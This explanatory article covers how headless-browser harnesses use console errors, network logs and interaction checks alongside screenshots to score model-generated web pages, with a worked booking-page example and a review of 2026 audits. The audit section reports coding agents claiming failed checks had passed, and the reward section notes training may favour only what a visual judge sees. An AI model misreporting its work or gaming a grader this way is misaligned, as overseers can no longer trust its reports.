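# Browser console errors and network logs as evidence alongside screenshots when judging generated web pages

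## How generated web pages are scored, and what a headless browser records

A language model can write a complete web page from a one-sentence request, including the HTML that holds the text and buttons, the CSS that sets the look, and the JavaScript that makes the page respond. People who train or compare such models need scores for far more pages than anyone can open by hand, so a program often opens each page in a browser, takes a screenshot and sends it to a second model to grade. While the page runs, the browser also records errors, failed downloads and loading times, which graders can use as evidence alongside the screenshot.

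Suppose someone asks for a tip calculator, and the model returns a page with a heading, a field for the bill, a slider for the tip and a large green "Calculate" button. The page looks finished in a screenshot, but pressing the button does nothing. One line of the script looks for an element named `calc`, but the HTML names the button `calculate`. The next line tries to attach a click handler to the missing element, and the script stops with the error "Cannot read properties of null". This is a silent failure, meaning a fault in what the page does that its screenshot does not show. The console log does show this one, because the error occurred while the page was loading.

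### From prompt to score

The harness is the program that drives the browser, collects the evidence and computes the score. It uses a headless browser, which is a real browser without a visible window. The harness loads the page, waits for it to settle, takes a screenshot and sends it to a visual judge, a vision-language model that scores pages from their screenshots. The judge normally also gets the original request, and sometimes other material. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a judge that marks both the source code and the screenshots against a checklist averaging about 26 items per task.

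The Qwen Team acknowledges that a screenshot captures only one state of the page, so it may miss a dropdown menu, a dialog or a section that appears on scrolling. Reading the code does not reliably fill the gap, since whether a form checks its input properly depends on what happens when the code runs. The team also notes that a page can run without errors and still be ugly or do the wrong thing when someone clicks, so a clean log is weak evidence that a page is good.

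The simplest way to use the scores is to average them for each model over many prompts and rank the models. People can also do the judging instead of a model. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes an arena, formerly called WebDev Arena, where a visitor types a request, gets two interactive pages from two anonymous models and votes for one. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the votes into one rating per model, chosen so that the chance of model A beating model B is e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are their ratings. The arena does not filter out applications with errors, so voters can penalize a page for a button that doesn't work, which a visual judge with one screenshot cannot test.

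The other use is training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a page, the harness returns a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that pages with higher rewards become more likely. The reward is the only information the training program has about the page's quality. If broken and working buttons earn the same reward, training does nothing to remove broken buttons, and it may well improve only the visual features that the judge scores highly.

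A widely used version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the training program compares them with each other. Each attempt i gets an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the advantage's size. (Some later variants skip dividing by the standard deviation.) For example, if a visual judge gave four attempts at the tip calculator rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the mean would be 0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.17. The first three attempts would each get an advantage of about +0.58, and the last would get −1.73. If the third page were the one with the dead button, training would reinforce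 it as strongly as the two working pages. If the harness took off 0.2 for the logged error, the rewards would become 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the third page's advantage would fall to about −0.30, so training would make that page less likely.

When all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A rule that gives zero to any page with an error has this effect whenever every attempt contains an error.

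### What the browser records

Runtime signals are everything the browser records while a page runs. They come from different sources and are evidence of quite different things.

**Console messages.** The console is a text log in the browser's developer tools. Programmers mostly use it to send generic information about their code, according to MDN, the documentation site for web developers that Mozilla started. The console standard from WHATWG, the standards body that browser makers run, includes the logging methods `debug`, `log`, `info`, `warn` and `error`. Microsoft's documentation shows the last three printing an informational message, a warning and an error. The programmer picks the method, so the level is only the programmer's opinion of how serious the message is, and a page can print "calculator ready" as an error. *Console API reference*, by Basques and Emelianova, documents that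 Chrome's `console.assert` also writes an error-level message when a condition is false, and the page keeps running.

Some console entries come from the browser itself. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, gives each of these entries a source, such as network, security or deprecation, and a level from verbose to error. If a harness counts all "console errors" together, its total combines two different kinds of message, the page's own and the browser's.

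**Uncaught exceptions.** JavaScript throws an exception when it cannot carry out an instruction. If the surrounding code catches the exception, the program continues and the browser reports nothing. Otherwise, the browser stops the running script or handler and reports the error. The report goes to the page's "error" event handler and to the console, according to a message from Domenic (2021) to developers of the WebKit browser engine. The message concerns `reportError()`, a function that lets programmers report any error in the same way, so a report can occasionally come from code that had already handled the error.

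The effect of an uncaught exception on the screenshot depends on how the page creates its elements. The tip calculator's heading and button are plain HTML, so they stay on the screen when the script fails. But Text Arena (Coding) instructs every model to write for React, a library that creates the page's elements with JavaScript. An uncaught exception while React first draws such a page usually leaves a blank window, which a visual judge can mark down without a log.

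**Unhandled promise rejections.** A promise is a JavaScript object that stands for a result still to come, such as a reply from a server. If the operation fails, the promise is "rejected". When the programmer has supplied no code to handle the rejection, the browser sends the page an `unhandledrejection` event and, according to MDN's *Window* reference, eventually prints an error in the console. The page can keep the error out of the console by canceling the event, which is one of several ways a page can hide its errors. The browser doesn't send the event for rejections that originate in a script from another site, because doing so could leak data.

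Code may also attach a handler to a promise rejection after the browser has reported it as unhandled. MDN documents a separate `rejectionhandled` event for this case. A harness that counts the first report but ignores this event penalizes the page for an error that its code later handled.

**Failed requests.** To load a page, a browser requests its images, fonts, scripts and data. A request is ordinarily said to fail when no response arrives or when the server returns an error status such as 404 (not found) or 503 (service unavailable), but browser tools count only the first case. The *Page* reference for Playwright, a widely used automation library, explains that a 404 or 503 is still a successful response in HTTP terms, so the `requestfailed` event fires only when the browser gets no HTTP response. A harness that listens only for that event will miss every image for which the server returns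 a 404. JavaScript's `fetch` function also resolves its promise on a 404, so a page that doesn't check the status will treat the error message as its data.

Missing files also differ in how much they damage the page. A missing stylesheet ruins the page's appearance, while a missing font may change it so little that no judge would notice. A missing script can stop every button from working. It may also produce several entries, a 404 and then an exception for each piece of code that relied on the script, so counting entries would overstate the number of faults.

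For some time before a browser drops an old feature, it logs a deprecation warning when a page uses that feature. The feature still works, but the page may break once it is removed. Libraries print similar notices about their own old functions, which appear as ordinary console messages at whatever level the library's programmers chose.

Largest contentful paint is the time from the start of loading until the browser draws the largest image or block of text in the window. Browsers stop updating it when the user first clicks, types or scrolls, so a harness that clicks too early records too short a time.

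Layout shift measures how much visible content moves without the user causing it. The score for one shift is the share of the window covered by the moving elements' old and new positions combined, multiplied by the distance they move as a fraction of the window's longer side. If a late-loading banner pushes a full-width form 296 pixels tall down by 64 pixels in a 1280 by 720 window, the form's old and new positions together cover 360 of the 720 pixels of height, or 0.5. The distance is 64/1280, or 0.05, so the score is 0.025. A page's overall score is the sum of the scores in its worst burst of shifts.

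Response to input, usually measured as "interaction to next paint", is the delay between a click, tap or keystroke and the next frame the browser draws. A page's figure is the delay for its slowest interaction, or close to the slowest on a page with many. A harness that only loads the page can't measure it. A fast response also doesn't show that a control works. The tip calculator's dead button would do very well on this measure because the browser has no code to run before it draws the next frame.

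### How the harness collects the record

Most of these tools are built on the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which lets an outside program inspect and control Chrome and related browsers. Chrome for Developers' *Chrome DevTools Protocol* guide describes the protocol as a set of domains, such as Network or Debugger, each with commands that a program can send and events that the browser sends back. One of the commands, `Page.captureScreenshot`, takes a screenshot, so a program can receive both the screenshot and the logs over the same connection.

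Few people write harnesses directly against the protocol. Playwright offers page events that a program can subscribe to in a line or two of code. Selenium, an older automation tool, can work on top of the protocol. Tessl's documentation shows Selenium converting the browser's console and exception events into its own objects. The main signals correspond as follows.

| Signal | Playwright | DevTools Protocol |
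|---|---|---|
| Console message from the page's code | `console` | `Runtime.consoleAPICalled` |
| Uncaught exception | `pageerror` | `Runtime.exceptionThrown` |
| Request without a response | `requestfailed` | `Network.loadingFailed` |
| Error status such as 404 | `response`, then check the status | `Network.responseReceived`, then check the status |
| Page crash, for example from lack of memory | `crash` | `Inspector.targetCrashed` |

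Chromium's exception event includes the error text, its line and column, and, where available, the chain of function calls that led to the error. A harness can pass these details to a judge or to a model that repairs the page. To capture timings, the harness can use Playwright to insert a script that runs before any of the page's own scripts and records paints and layout shifts from the start.

A harness that opens the page before attaching its listener may miss anything that fails in between. Grafana Labs' documentation for k6, a testing tool with page events much like Playwright's, marks this order as incorrect. The tip calculator's error happens in that window, so a harness that made this mistake would record the page as error-free. A program that switches on Chromium's log of the browser's own entries late still receives the entries collected so far.

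Playwright also stores messages for a harness to fetch later, but only the last 200 or so. A game that prints a line on every frame, at 60 frames a second, pushes out an early error message in less than four seconds. A harness can avoid this by listening to events as they arrive.

Deciding when to stop collecting is harder. By default, Playwright treats a page as loaded once the browser's `load` event fires, but a script that requests data from a server may fail well after that. Playwright can instead wait until the page has had no network connections for half a second, but its documentation discourages this for testing and recommends checking for the content itself. A page that contacts its server continually might never go half a second without a connection, and a script on a three-second timer can run after the wait has ended.

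Code that has not run cannot throw an exception, however long the browser waits. WHATWG's HTML standard lists the ways a page's code can run, which include script elements and handlers for events such as clicks. If the tip calculator's mistake were instead in the click handler, the button would still trigger the handler, but the handler would look for the results box under the wrong name. The screenshot and log would both look fine after the page loaded, and the exception would appear only when someone pressed "Calculate".

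The harness has to press the button to catch such a fault. The Qwen Team built a second judge whose harness clicks, types and scrolls through a planned list of actions. After each action, it captures a screenshot, the changes to the page's elements and the console output. Such a record is called an interaction trace. Playwright lets a harness clear the stored messages and errors between actions, which makes it easier to tie an exception to the click that caused it.

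A working page can also look broken when the harness clicks on it. Suppose the calculator shows its answer in a pop-up alert. If the harness has no listener for dialogs, Playwright dismisses the alert automatically. The screenshots before and after the click are identical, the log is empty, and a judge could reasonably conclude that the button doesn't work. With a listener, the harness can record the alert's text, but it must then close the dialog itself, or the page freezes and the click never finishes.

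## A worked example: six versions of one booking page

Suppose a user asks for a small hotel's booking page, where guests can open a menu, pick an arrival date from a calendar and press "Book" to get a confirmation with the price. The six versions below are invented, so they don't show how often models make each mistake.

- Version A works and logs nothing, but it looks plain.
- Version B looks good, but pressing "Book" causes an error.
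- Version C looks good and works, but a script that counts visitors is missing from the server.
- Version D has B's fault, and its code hides the error.
- Version E looks good, but a script fails during loading, so the menu and calendar are dead.
- Version F looks good, but its buttons have no code behind them.

### How the working page loads

All six versions share most of their HTML:

```html
<link rel="icon" href="data:,">
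<link rel="stylesheet" href="hotel.css">
<button id="menu">Menu</button>
<nav id="links" hidden>Rooms, Prices, Contact</nav>
<img src="room.jpg" alt="Double room with a sea view">
<div id="calendar"><button>1</button> <button>2</button> ... </div>
<p>Arriving on <span id="date">3</span> May</p>
<button id="book" data-price="120">Book</button>
<p id="message"></p>
<script src="dates.js" defer></script>
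<script src="book.js" defer></script>
```

Version A looks plain because it leaves out the `hotel.css` line. The first line gives the page an empty icon. Without it, the browser may ask the server for an icon file, and Chrome logs a 404 if there isn't one, as the user zero298 explains in the forum thread *fetch api chrome and 404 errors*. This error can appear even when nothing is wrong with the page.

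In the working version, `dates.js` runs the menu and the calendar:

```js
document.getElementById("menu").addEventListener("click", () => {
  const links = document.getElementById("links");
  links.hidden = !links.hidden;
});
for (const day of document.querySelectorAll("#calendar button")) {
  day.addEventListener("click", () => {
    document.getElementById("date").textContent = day.textContent;
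  });
}
```

The other file, `book.js`, writes the confirmation:

```js
const book = document.getElementById("book");
book.addEventListener("click", () => {
  const date = document.getElementById("date").textContent;
  const price = Number(book.dataset.price);
  document.getElementById("message").textContent =
    "Booked for " + date + " May, €" + price.toFixed(2);
});
```

MDN's *Populating the page* describes how a browser turns HTML and CSS files into a picture. The browser builds a tree of elements, called the DOM, from the HTML and a set of style rules from the CSS. It then combines the two, works out the size and position of the visible elements, and paints them. It tries to draw what it can before the whole file has arrived.

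An ordinary script element makes the browser stop reading the HTML until the script has run. With the `defer` attribute, which WHATWG's *Scripting* chapter lists for script elements, the browser downloads `dates.js` and `book.js` while it builds the page, and runs them in order once it has read all the HTML. By then it may already have painted the photo, the calendar and the buttons.

So even version A can briefly show buttons that do nothing. MDN warns that a painted page may not respond yet, and gives an example in which JavaScript keeps the browser busy for more than 1.5 seconds. If a harness clicks "Book" before `book.js` has run, nothing happens, and the harness could wrongly record a working page as broken.

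### Why version E still looks finished

In version E, `dates.js` begins with two extra lines, which are meant to restore the date that a returning guest chose last time:

```js
const saved = JSON.parse(localStorage.getItem("stay"));
document.getElementById("date").textContent = saved.date;
```

`localStorage` keeps a site's data in the browser between visits. On a first visit it has nothing under the name "stay", so `saved` is null and the second line throws "Cannot read properties of null (reading 'date')". The error stops the script before it reaches the later lines that make the menu and calendar work.

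According to WHATWG's *Living Standard* (2024), the browser then stops evaluating the script, reports the exception, cleans up and returns. None of these steps removes an element from the DOM, so the calendar and the buttons, which came from the HTML, stay where they were.

It makes little difference whether the browser had painted the page before the error. If it hadn't, the elements would still be in the DOM, and the browser would draw them at the next opportunity.

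The browser then runs `book.js` as usual. Reid notes in *Uncaught Exception Handling* (2015) that an uncaught exception in one script element does not stop later ones from running. The "Book" button in version E therefore works, but only for the date already on the page. A guest who wants May 7 can click the 7, see no change, press "Book" anyway and end up with a room for May 3.

How much of a page an error disables depends on how the model arranged the code. If all the code had been in one script, in the same order, the "Book" button wouldn't work either. If the two extra lines had come at the end of `dates.js`, the same error would appear in the log, but every button would work.

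Syntax errors do more damage than exceptions like this one. The browser has to parse a whole script before running any of it, so a missing bracket on the last line stops the entire script from running. Under the WHATWG specification, some faulty imports have the same effect. A module is a script that can import code from other scripts, and a line such as `import moment from "moment"` only works if the page also has an import map, a table that gives the address of each named library. Without the map, the browser runs none of the module. An error in one module can also stop another. If `book.js` imported `dates.js`, the browser would have to run `dates.js` first, and the exception there would stop both.

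An exception does visibly break some pages. Many designs make each block transparent at first, then fade it in with a script. If the script fails, the blocks stay invisible but still take up space, so the screenshot has large empty gaps.

A page built with React would probably come out blank if E's error happened while React was drawing it. React's *Error Boundaries* page explains that, since version 16, React removes its whole tree of components after an error that no "error boundary" catches. An error boundary is a component that can show a replacement, such as "Something went wrong". After some debate, the React team decided that leaving a corrupted interface on the screen was worse than removing it, because someone using a chat program, for example, could send a message to the wrong person. Version E supports that policy, since a blank page would keep users from booking the wrong night.

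### The same mistake with and without a log entry

Version B differs from the working page in one line of `book.js`:

```js
const price = book.dataset.price;
```

The model left out `Number(...)`. Values in HTML attributes are text, so `price` is the text "120", and text has no `toFixed` function. When the page loads, the browser attaches the click handler and reaches the end of `book.js` without an error, so the log is empty at that point.

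When someone presses "Book", the click handler throws "price.toFixed is not a function" before it writes the confirmation. The browser logs the exception and leaves the page unchanged. The menu and calendar still work. Each click runs the handler again and throws the same error, so a harness that presses the button three times gets three log entries for one mistake. React wouldn't make the fault visible either, because click handlers run outside rendering and React keeps the components on the screen when one throws.

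Version D contains the same mistake inside a `try` block:

```js
book.addEventListener("click", () => {
  try {
    const date = document.getElementById("date").textContent;
    const price = book.dataset.price;
    document.getElementById("message").textContent =
      "Booked for " + date + " May, €" + price.toFixed(2);
  } catch (error) {}
});
```

In D, the exception occurs at the same point as in B, and the guest sees the same result. But D's `catch` block receives the exception and does nothing, so Playwright's `pageerror` event doesn't fire and the log stays empty.

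If the model had put `console.error(error)` inside the braces, the log would contain an error message but still no uncaught exception. A harness that counts only exceptions would treat this page as clean, but one that counts console errors would not.

Version F has the same HTML as B, without the two script elements at the end, so the browser runs no scripts and reports no errors, either at load or after a click. Playwright reports no error either. According to the Playwright reference, its click function waits until a button is ready for clicking, scrolls to it if necessary and clicks its center. A button with no code behind it can pass all of those checks, so the click succeeds even though it has no effect on the page.

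Even comparing screenshots from before and after the click can mislead. If `hotel.css` darkens a button after a click, the two images differ, and a judge might take the darker button as a sign that the page responded.

### Missing files

Version C works exactly like the working page, and adds one line:

```html
<script src="analytics.js" async></script>
```

The server has no such file and returns a 404. A contributor to WebKit's bug tracker quoted a 2010 draft of the HTML standard, under which the browser doesn't run the script in this case and only sends an "error" event to the script element. The event doesn't "bubble", meaning it doesn't travel from the element to the page around it, so an ordinary error listener on the window will miss it, though the same listener would record E's exception.

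Whether the console log includes the 404 depends on the tool. Chrome prints a "Failed to load resource" message, which Chromium logs under the source "network". WebDriver BiDi, a newer standard for controlling browsers, has a log event that reports only console calls and unhandled JavaScript errors, according to MDN's *log.entryAdded event*. A harness that relied on this event alone would find nothing wrong with version C, and would need the network log to detect the missing file.

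The missing `analytics.js` does no harm because no other code on the page uses it. If the "Book" handler began by calling `track("booking")`, and `track` was supposed to come from the missing file, the handler would throw "track is not defined" and stop, and C would be as broken as B. The 404 at load would be the same in both cases, so a harness can't tell from that entry alone how serious it is.

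Some servers answer every unknown address with the site's home page and a success status. The browser would then try to run that HTML as JavaScript and report "Unexpected token '<'". Version C would have a clean network log and an exception in the console, but the exception would be a false alarm because every button would still work.

The missing file could also affect the screenshot. If the model had left out `async` and put the line at the top of the page, the browser would have to wait for the server's response before reading the rest of the HTML. A 404 usually arrives quickly, but a server that never responded could keep the page blank until the request timed out. In a harness without internet access, such failures might occur on pages that load normally elsewhere.

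The "Book" button itself might depend on a request. A more realistic hotel page would send the booking to a server:

```js
book.addEventListener("click", async () => {
  const date = document.getElementById("date").textContent;
  await fetch("/api/bookings", { method: "POST", body: date });
  document.getElementById("message").textContent =
    "Booked for " + date + " May";
});
```

If the server has no `/api/bookings`, it returns a 404, and the guest reads "Booked for 3 May" although no booking was recorded. MDN explains that the promise from `fetch` rejects only when the request itself fails, for example because of a network error or a malformed address. A 404 is still a response, so `fetch` fulfills the promise with a response object as soon as the status and headers arrive. The object's `ok` property is false, but this code never checks it.

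A `try` block around the request wouldn't help. In web.dev's *Implement error handling when using the Fetch API*, a server always returns status 429, "Too Many Requests", and the response never reaches the `catch` block. The code has to check the status itself. MDN's example throws an error if `response.ok` is false, catches it a few lines later and prints it with `console.error`. The version that checks the status therefore puts an extra error message in the console, and a harness that only counts messages would score it below the version that shows the guest false information.

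If the handler's next line tried to parse the server's reply as JSON, a common data format, and the reply was an HTML "not found" page, parsing would fail. Because the handler is an `async` function, the browser would report an unhandled promise rejection, and the 404 would then have led to a JavaScript error.

Missing images, fonts and stylesheets aren't always visible in a screenshot. If `room.jpg` is missing, Chrome normally draws a small broken-image symbol with the alt text "Double room with a sea view", and a visual judge has a fair chance of noticing. If the page used the same photo as a CSS background, the guest would see only the color behind it, which can look deliberate. A broken image far below the first screen won't appear unless the harness scrolls or captures the full page.

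When a font is missing, the browser usually uses the next one on the page's list, so "Harbor Hotel" in Georgia looks much like it would in the intended font. Icon fonts are an exception. Some draw a symbol in place of a word, so without the font the three-line menu icon becomes the word "menu", often squeezed into a space made for a symbol.

Browsers apply their own default styles before the page's CSS, as MDN describes. If `hotel.css` is missing, only those defaults remain, typically black text on white with the elements stacked down the page. Version B would then look just like version A in a screenshot, but the 404 for `hotel.css`, which appears in both the network log and Chrome's console, shows that version B was supposed to have its own styles.

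### What each kind of evidence contains

The table shows results for a harness that attaches its listeners before loading the page, waits until both scripts have run, and then clicks "Menu", a date and "Book". "Log" here means Chrome's console output, including uncaught exceptions.

| Version | Works for the guest? | Screenshot at load | Log at load | Network log | Log after clicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
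| A | Yes | Plain | Empty | No errors | Empty |
| B | No, "Book" fails | Good | Empty | No errors | TypeError |
| C | Yes | Good | 404 message | 404 for `analytics.js` | Nothing new |
| D | No, "Book" fails | Good | Empty | No errors | Empty |
| E | Partly, menu and calendar are dead | Good | TypeError | No errors | Nothing new |
| F | No, nothing works | Good | Empty | No errors | Empty |

None of the four broken versions looks broken in a screenshot. A judge with only the screenshots would rank A last, although A is one of the two versions that work. Faults are visible only in the variations described above, such as the React page that goes blank or the page with the missing photo.

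B and E have faults that only the logs expose. E's error appears as soon as the page loads, but B's appears only if the harness presses the right button. C also has a log entry, but it is a false alarm. A rule that rejected every page with an error at load would reject C and E but keep B, D and F.

D and F escape both the screenshot and the logs. Their log entries are the same as A's, and their screenshots look better. To catch them, the harness needs to know what should happen after a click and check whether it did:

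```js
await page.locator("#book").click();
await page.locator("#message").textContent();
// expected: "Booked for 3 May, €120.00"
```

A, C and E pass this check, while B, D and F leave the message empty. E passes because its "Book" button works. E and F would fail a second check that opens the menu and picks another date, so only A and C pass both.

The checks can't replace the logs, though. They find an empty message for both B and D, but B's log also shows the faulty line, which helps a model repair the page. The page that sends its booking to a missing address would pass a check for the words "Booked for 3 May", because the confirmation appears on the screen. It throws no exception either, so the harness has to find the 404 in the requests made after the click.

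## Audits of generated applications that look right but do not work

Four studies from 2026 had models build applications and then checked which parts worked. Each found many applications that looked finished but failed in use. Together they give some idea of whether real models more often produce pages like version B of the booking page, whose error appears in the log, or like version F, whose dead buttons leave no trace there. None of the studies reports how often the browser logged an error, so most of what follows about the logs is inferred from the code or from the papers' descriptions.

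### How the studies tested applications

*VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, language models that write files, run commands and correct their own work over many steps. The agents received finished designs for ten web applications and eight Android ones, and had to build each with a working server and database. People had already marked every control in the designs that should do something, including 3,253 on the web pages, and recorded what each should do.

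The web harness uses Playwright to find these controls in the finished application and try them. Each control gets one score from 0 to 1 for being where the design puts it and another for responding properly. The joint score multiplies the two for each control and averages the products, so a correctly placed button that doesn't respond scores 0.

*UI2App* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on building working React versions of 95 open-source applications from screenshots alone, with 3 to 14 screenshots per application. The models had to infer how each application should behave, for example, that "Add to Cart" should change the cart. The interaction score runs from 0 to 100, and an effect that must persist when the user moves to another page counts three times as much as a simple toggle.

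A language model, GPT-6 Luna, assigned these scores by reading the source code and looking at screenshots, without running the applications. People who ran a subset of 45 applications agreed with it on 81.8% of outcomes, and their results ranked the six models in the same order. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for judging whether a single button works.

Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages*, recorded sessions averaging about 8.5 actions on 103 pages from real websites. Six models had to rebuild each page as a single HTML file from the screenshots and, in some runs, a list of the actions. A browser agent (a model that operates a browser) then tried to repeat the session on the new page in at most twice the original number of steps.

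In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied dashboards for what-if questions, such as how profit changes if marketing spending rises by 15%. Three LLMs each wrote programs for 150 questions. Every program had to train a predictive model in Python and show the results in a React page with sliders and a chart.

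Three of the studies scored appearance and function separately. So did *IWR-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark on which 28 models rebuilt websites from screen recordings. The scales differ, so only the two figures within a row are worth comparing, and only roughly.

| Benchmark and systems | Appearance | Function |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA, mean of 14 systems on the web | 0.642 (placement) | 0.543 |
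| UI2App, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 73.2 of 100 | 8.1 of 100 |
| Wu and colleagues, six models without the action list | 0.71 to 0.79 (image similarity) | 23% to 52% of sessions completed |
| IWR-Bench, GPT-5 | 64.25% | 24.39% |

The image similarity in the third row covers only the steps the agent matched, so it leaves out the worst pages. VISTA tests the newest systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, and has the smallest gap. Better models may explain the smaller gap, but VISTA's agents also got written requirements and could test their own work.

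The UI2App row matters most for rewards. Gemini led on appearance and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 71.3, but Claude scored 36.8 on interactions, more than four times Gemini's score. A harness that scored only appearance would rank Gemini higher, even though its interactions work less often.

### Applications that fail before anyone clicks

Some generated applications never produce a usable page, which a screenshot would expose. Gathani and colleagues found no working interface in 31 of GPT-5's 150 programs (20.7%), 67 of GPT-4o's 150 (44.7%) and 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 150 (17.3%).

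The browser's log might not show an error in the Python half of a program. If that half crashes while training the predictive model, the error goes to Python's own output, and the browser may never receive a page to load. The study captured the error text for failed programs but doesn't separate Python errors from browser errors.

In UI2App, 101 of 570 applications still failed after the model had up to three attempts to fix them using the error messages. Most failed during the build, the step that turns React source files into files a browser can load. In 34.7% of the failures, the model had imported an icon that the installed version of the icon library didn't contain. In another 24.8%, it had overwritten the project's list of packages, often with versions that don't exist. These errors appear in the output of the build tools, and the browser has nothing to open.

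A few applications passed the build and then failed in the browser. GLM-4.6V wrote a marketplace whose home page used a component called `CollectionCard` without importing it. The build succeeded because the build tool doesn't check for undefined names, but the page threw a ReferenceError when React first tried to render it. The page then failed the harness's test for meaningful content. The screenshot and the log would both reveal this fault, as with the blank React page in the booking example.

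The repair rounds reduced failures of this kind considerably. The share of applications that ran rose from 68.4% to 83.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 24.2% to 52.6% for GLM-4.6V. But GPT-5.4 still ranked fifth of six on interactions. The rounds began only when the build failed or the home page didn't appear, so a model got no message about a dead button on a page that loaded.

Wu and colleagues attribute 7.4% of failed runs to blank pages or pages that never offered anything to click. GLM-4.5V produced 40 of these roughly 71 runs. They conclude that its pages often abort during startup, which would normally leave an exception in the console log. But they give no console data to confirm this, and a page can also be blank because the model's output ended before the visible content began.

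### Controls with nothing behind them

In VISTA, finished pages with dead controls are much more common than pages that fail completely. Guo and colleagues audited 12 systems and found at least one control that didn't respond in 90.1% of the scored web applications. Only 13.6% of applications had a joint score below 0.2, so most of those with a dead control worked at least partly.

The agents did not report these faults reliably. In 8.3% of all runs, the agent claimed that a failed check had passed. One agent's test script stopped because a download tool was missing, yet the agent reported a successful login and working pages in its closing message.

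One of Chen and colleagues' tasks includes a text editor with a row of formatting buttons above an empty document. GPT-5.4 reproduced its appearance convincingly, but the document area is an ordinary block of HTML that users cannot type in, and the formatting buttons have no code behind them. When the researchers tried typing a test string, the screenshots before and after were identical.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 made the same area editable, and Kimi K2.5 also connected the formatting buttons. GLM-4.6V's editor accepted text, but its buttons did nothing. Gemini left out the editor page.

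The researchers don't report what the browser logged for GPT-5.4's editor, but little could have caused an error, because typing over a plain block of HTML runs none of the page's code. The editor is a real instance of version F, and neither the screenshot at load nor the log would show the problem.

Several other UI2App applications have the same fault. On a language-learning page, four of the six models produced a "Check" button with no handler, and only Claude's version checked the answer and awarded points. On a music page, four models produced note pads that make no sound. Gemini's pads shrink slightly when pressed, so a screenshot taken during the press would suggest that they work. Kimi's pads do play notes, but screenshots can't record sound, so a harness that compared images might give the silent and working pads the same score.

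VISTA's dead controls are harder to classify. Some may have no handler, like F, while others may have a handler that throws an exception, like B, or hides one, like D. Since these applications have servers, a button might also do nothing because its request failed, which the network log would show. Guo and colleagues don't break the 90.1% down by cause, so the figure doesn't show how many of the dead controls a log would have exposed.

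The figure also depends heavily on how often the probe makes mistakes. A web application in VISTA has about 325 marked controls on average, of which the harness scores the navigation links, input fields, toggles and clicks with a defined action. Suppose it tests 230 controls in a perfect application and wrongly calls 1% of them dead, independently of one another. The chance of at least one false report is then

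1 − 0.99^230 ≈ 0.90

so the harness would find a "dead control" in about 90% of perfect applications.

Guo and colleagues checked their probes against human judgment on only 24 controls. Three raters looked at screenshots from before and after each interaction, and the probe's results matched their judgments in 88% of cases. An earlier version, which tested navigation by checking whether the page's address changed, matched them only 50% of the time. Many applications replace the content without changing the address, and some change the address but show a fallback page.

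The probe and the raters agreed on 88% of the 24 controls, so they disagreed on about three. The paper attributes these disagreements to edge cases in input fields but doesn't say whether the probe was too strict or too lenient. Because the raters also worked from screenshots, they would have missed the same things as the probe, such as a button that copies text to the clipboard without showing a message.

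The probe may also try the wrong element. The agents had to attach exact labels to only about four to six elements per page, but an average page has 26 marked controls, so the harness has to find most of the controls by position and type. If it picks a caption next to a button instead of the button, the click will do nothing.

The average behavior score of 0.543 is better evidence than the 90.1% figure that many controls fail, because it averages over all the scored controls. A 1% error rate in the probe would barely change that average but could account for nearly all of the 90.1%.

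### Missing elements and missing selectors

Wu and colleagues found far fewer dead controls, attributing only 2.1% of failed runs to a control that was on the page but produced no visible response. Their result differs from VISTA's mostly because of how failures are counted. VISTA counts an application if even one of its hundreds of controls is dead, while Wu and colleagues assign each failed run a single cause.

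Their largest category, at 45.4%, is a missing element or selector. A selector is the description a program uses to find an element, such as `#book` for the button on the booking page. The category covers pages where the model left out a button and pages where the browser agent couldn't find the one it needed. A typical explanation in their data is "element index 41 was not found". The model may have left out that element, or the agent may have been using old numbering after the page changed.

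A missing element and an element the agent failed to find would leave different evidence. A visual judge with the original screenshots could notice a missing search box, but probably not a missing menu item that should appear only after a click. If the element is there and the agent failed to find it, the screenshot looks right because the page is right. A missing element puts an exception in the log only if a script tries to use it, as the tip calculator's script did.

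To reduce the risk of blaming the page for the agent's mistakes, the researchers kept only websites on which the agent could complete the whole session. However, a generated page may look the same as the original but have quite different code, so success on the original doesn't guarantee that the agent can operate the copy.

Giving the models a list of the actions cut GPT-5's cases in this category from 46 to 15 and Grok 4's from 48 to 25. Wu and colleagues think that knowing an element's name helps the model connect the element to the right code. The published numbers fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that models given the list used the same names the agent later looked for. That would make the pages easier to test without making them work better for a person.

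The classification also has weaknesses. A language model wrote a sentence explaining each failure, and a program sorted the sentences by matching patterns in the text. Two people checked 50 of them and agreed with the program on 42, which shows that the program sorts explanations well. But they were labeling the same sentences, so the check didn't test whether the explanations were correct.

The totals don't match either. The success rates imply 733 failures in 1,236 runs, but the table of causes covers 959. A run counts as a success when the agent declares the task finished within the step limit, so the extra 226 may be runs in which the agent missed a step but still declared the task finished. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The 45.4% is best read as a rough indication that finding the right element is a common problem, for the models or for the test.

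### Controls that work and give the wrong answer

A page can also respond to every click and still be wrong. One question in the what-if study is how much two kinds of advertising must increase for sales to pass $950,000, counting only weeks in one division with fewer than 15,000 affiliate impressions. GPT-5 built a complete dashboard with sliders, summary cards and a heat map. The dashboard showed the target as out of reach, with a highest possible sales figure of $933,027.

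Gathani and colleagues traced this to two mistakes in the code. The program used the 15,000 limit to calculate the starting values but trained its predictive model on every week in the division. It then tried a fixed set of increases that were too small to change the prediction much. The researchers' own system, which writes down the intended analysis before building the page, found increases that raised predicted sales to $1,253,612. That figure is a prediction, so it doesn't prove that the advertising would work, but the mistakes in GPT-5's program are visible in the code.

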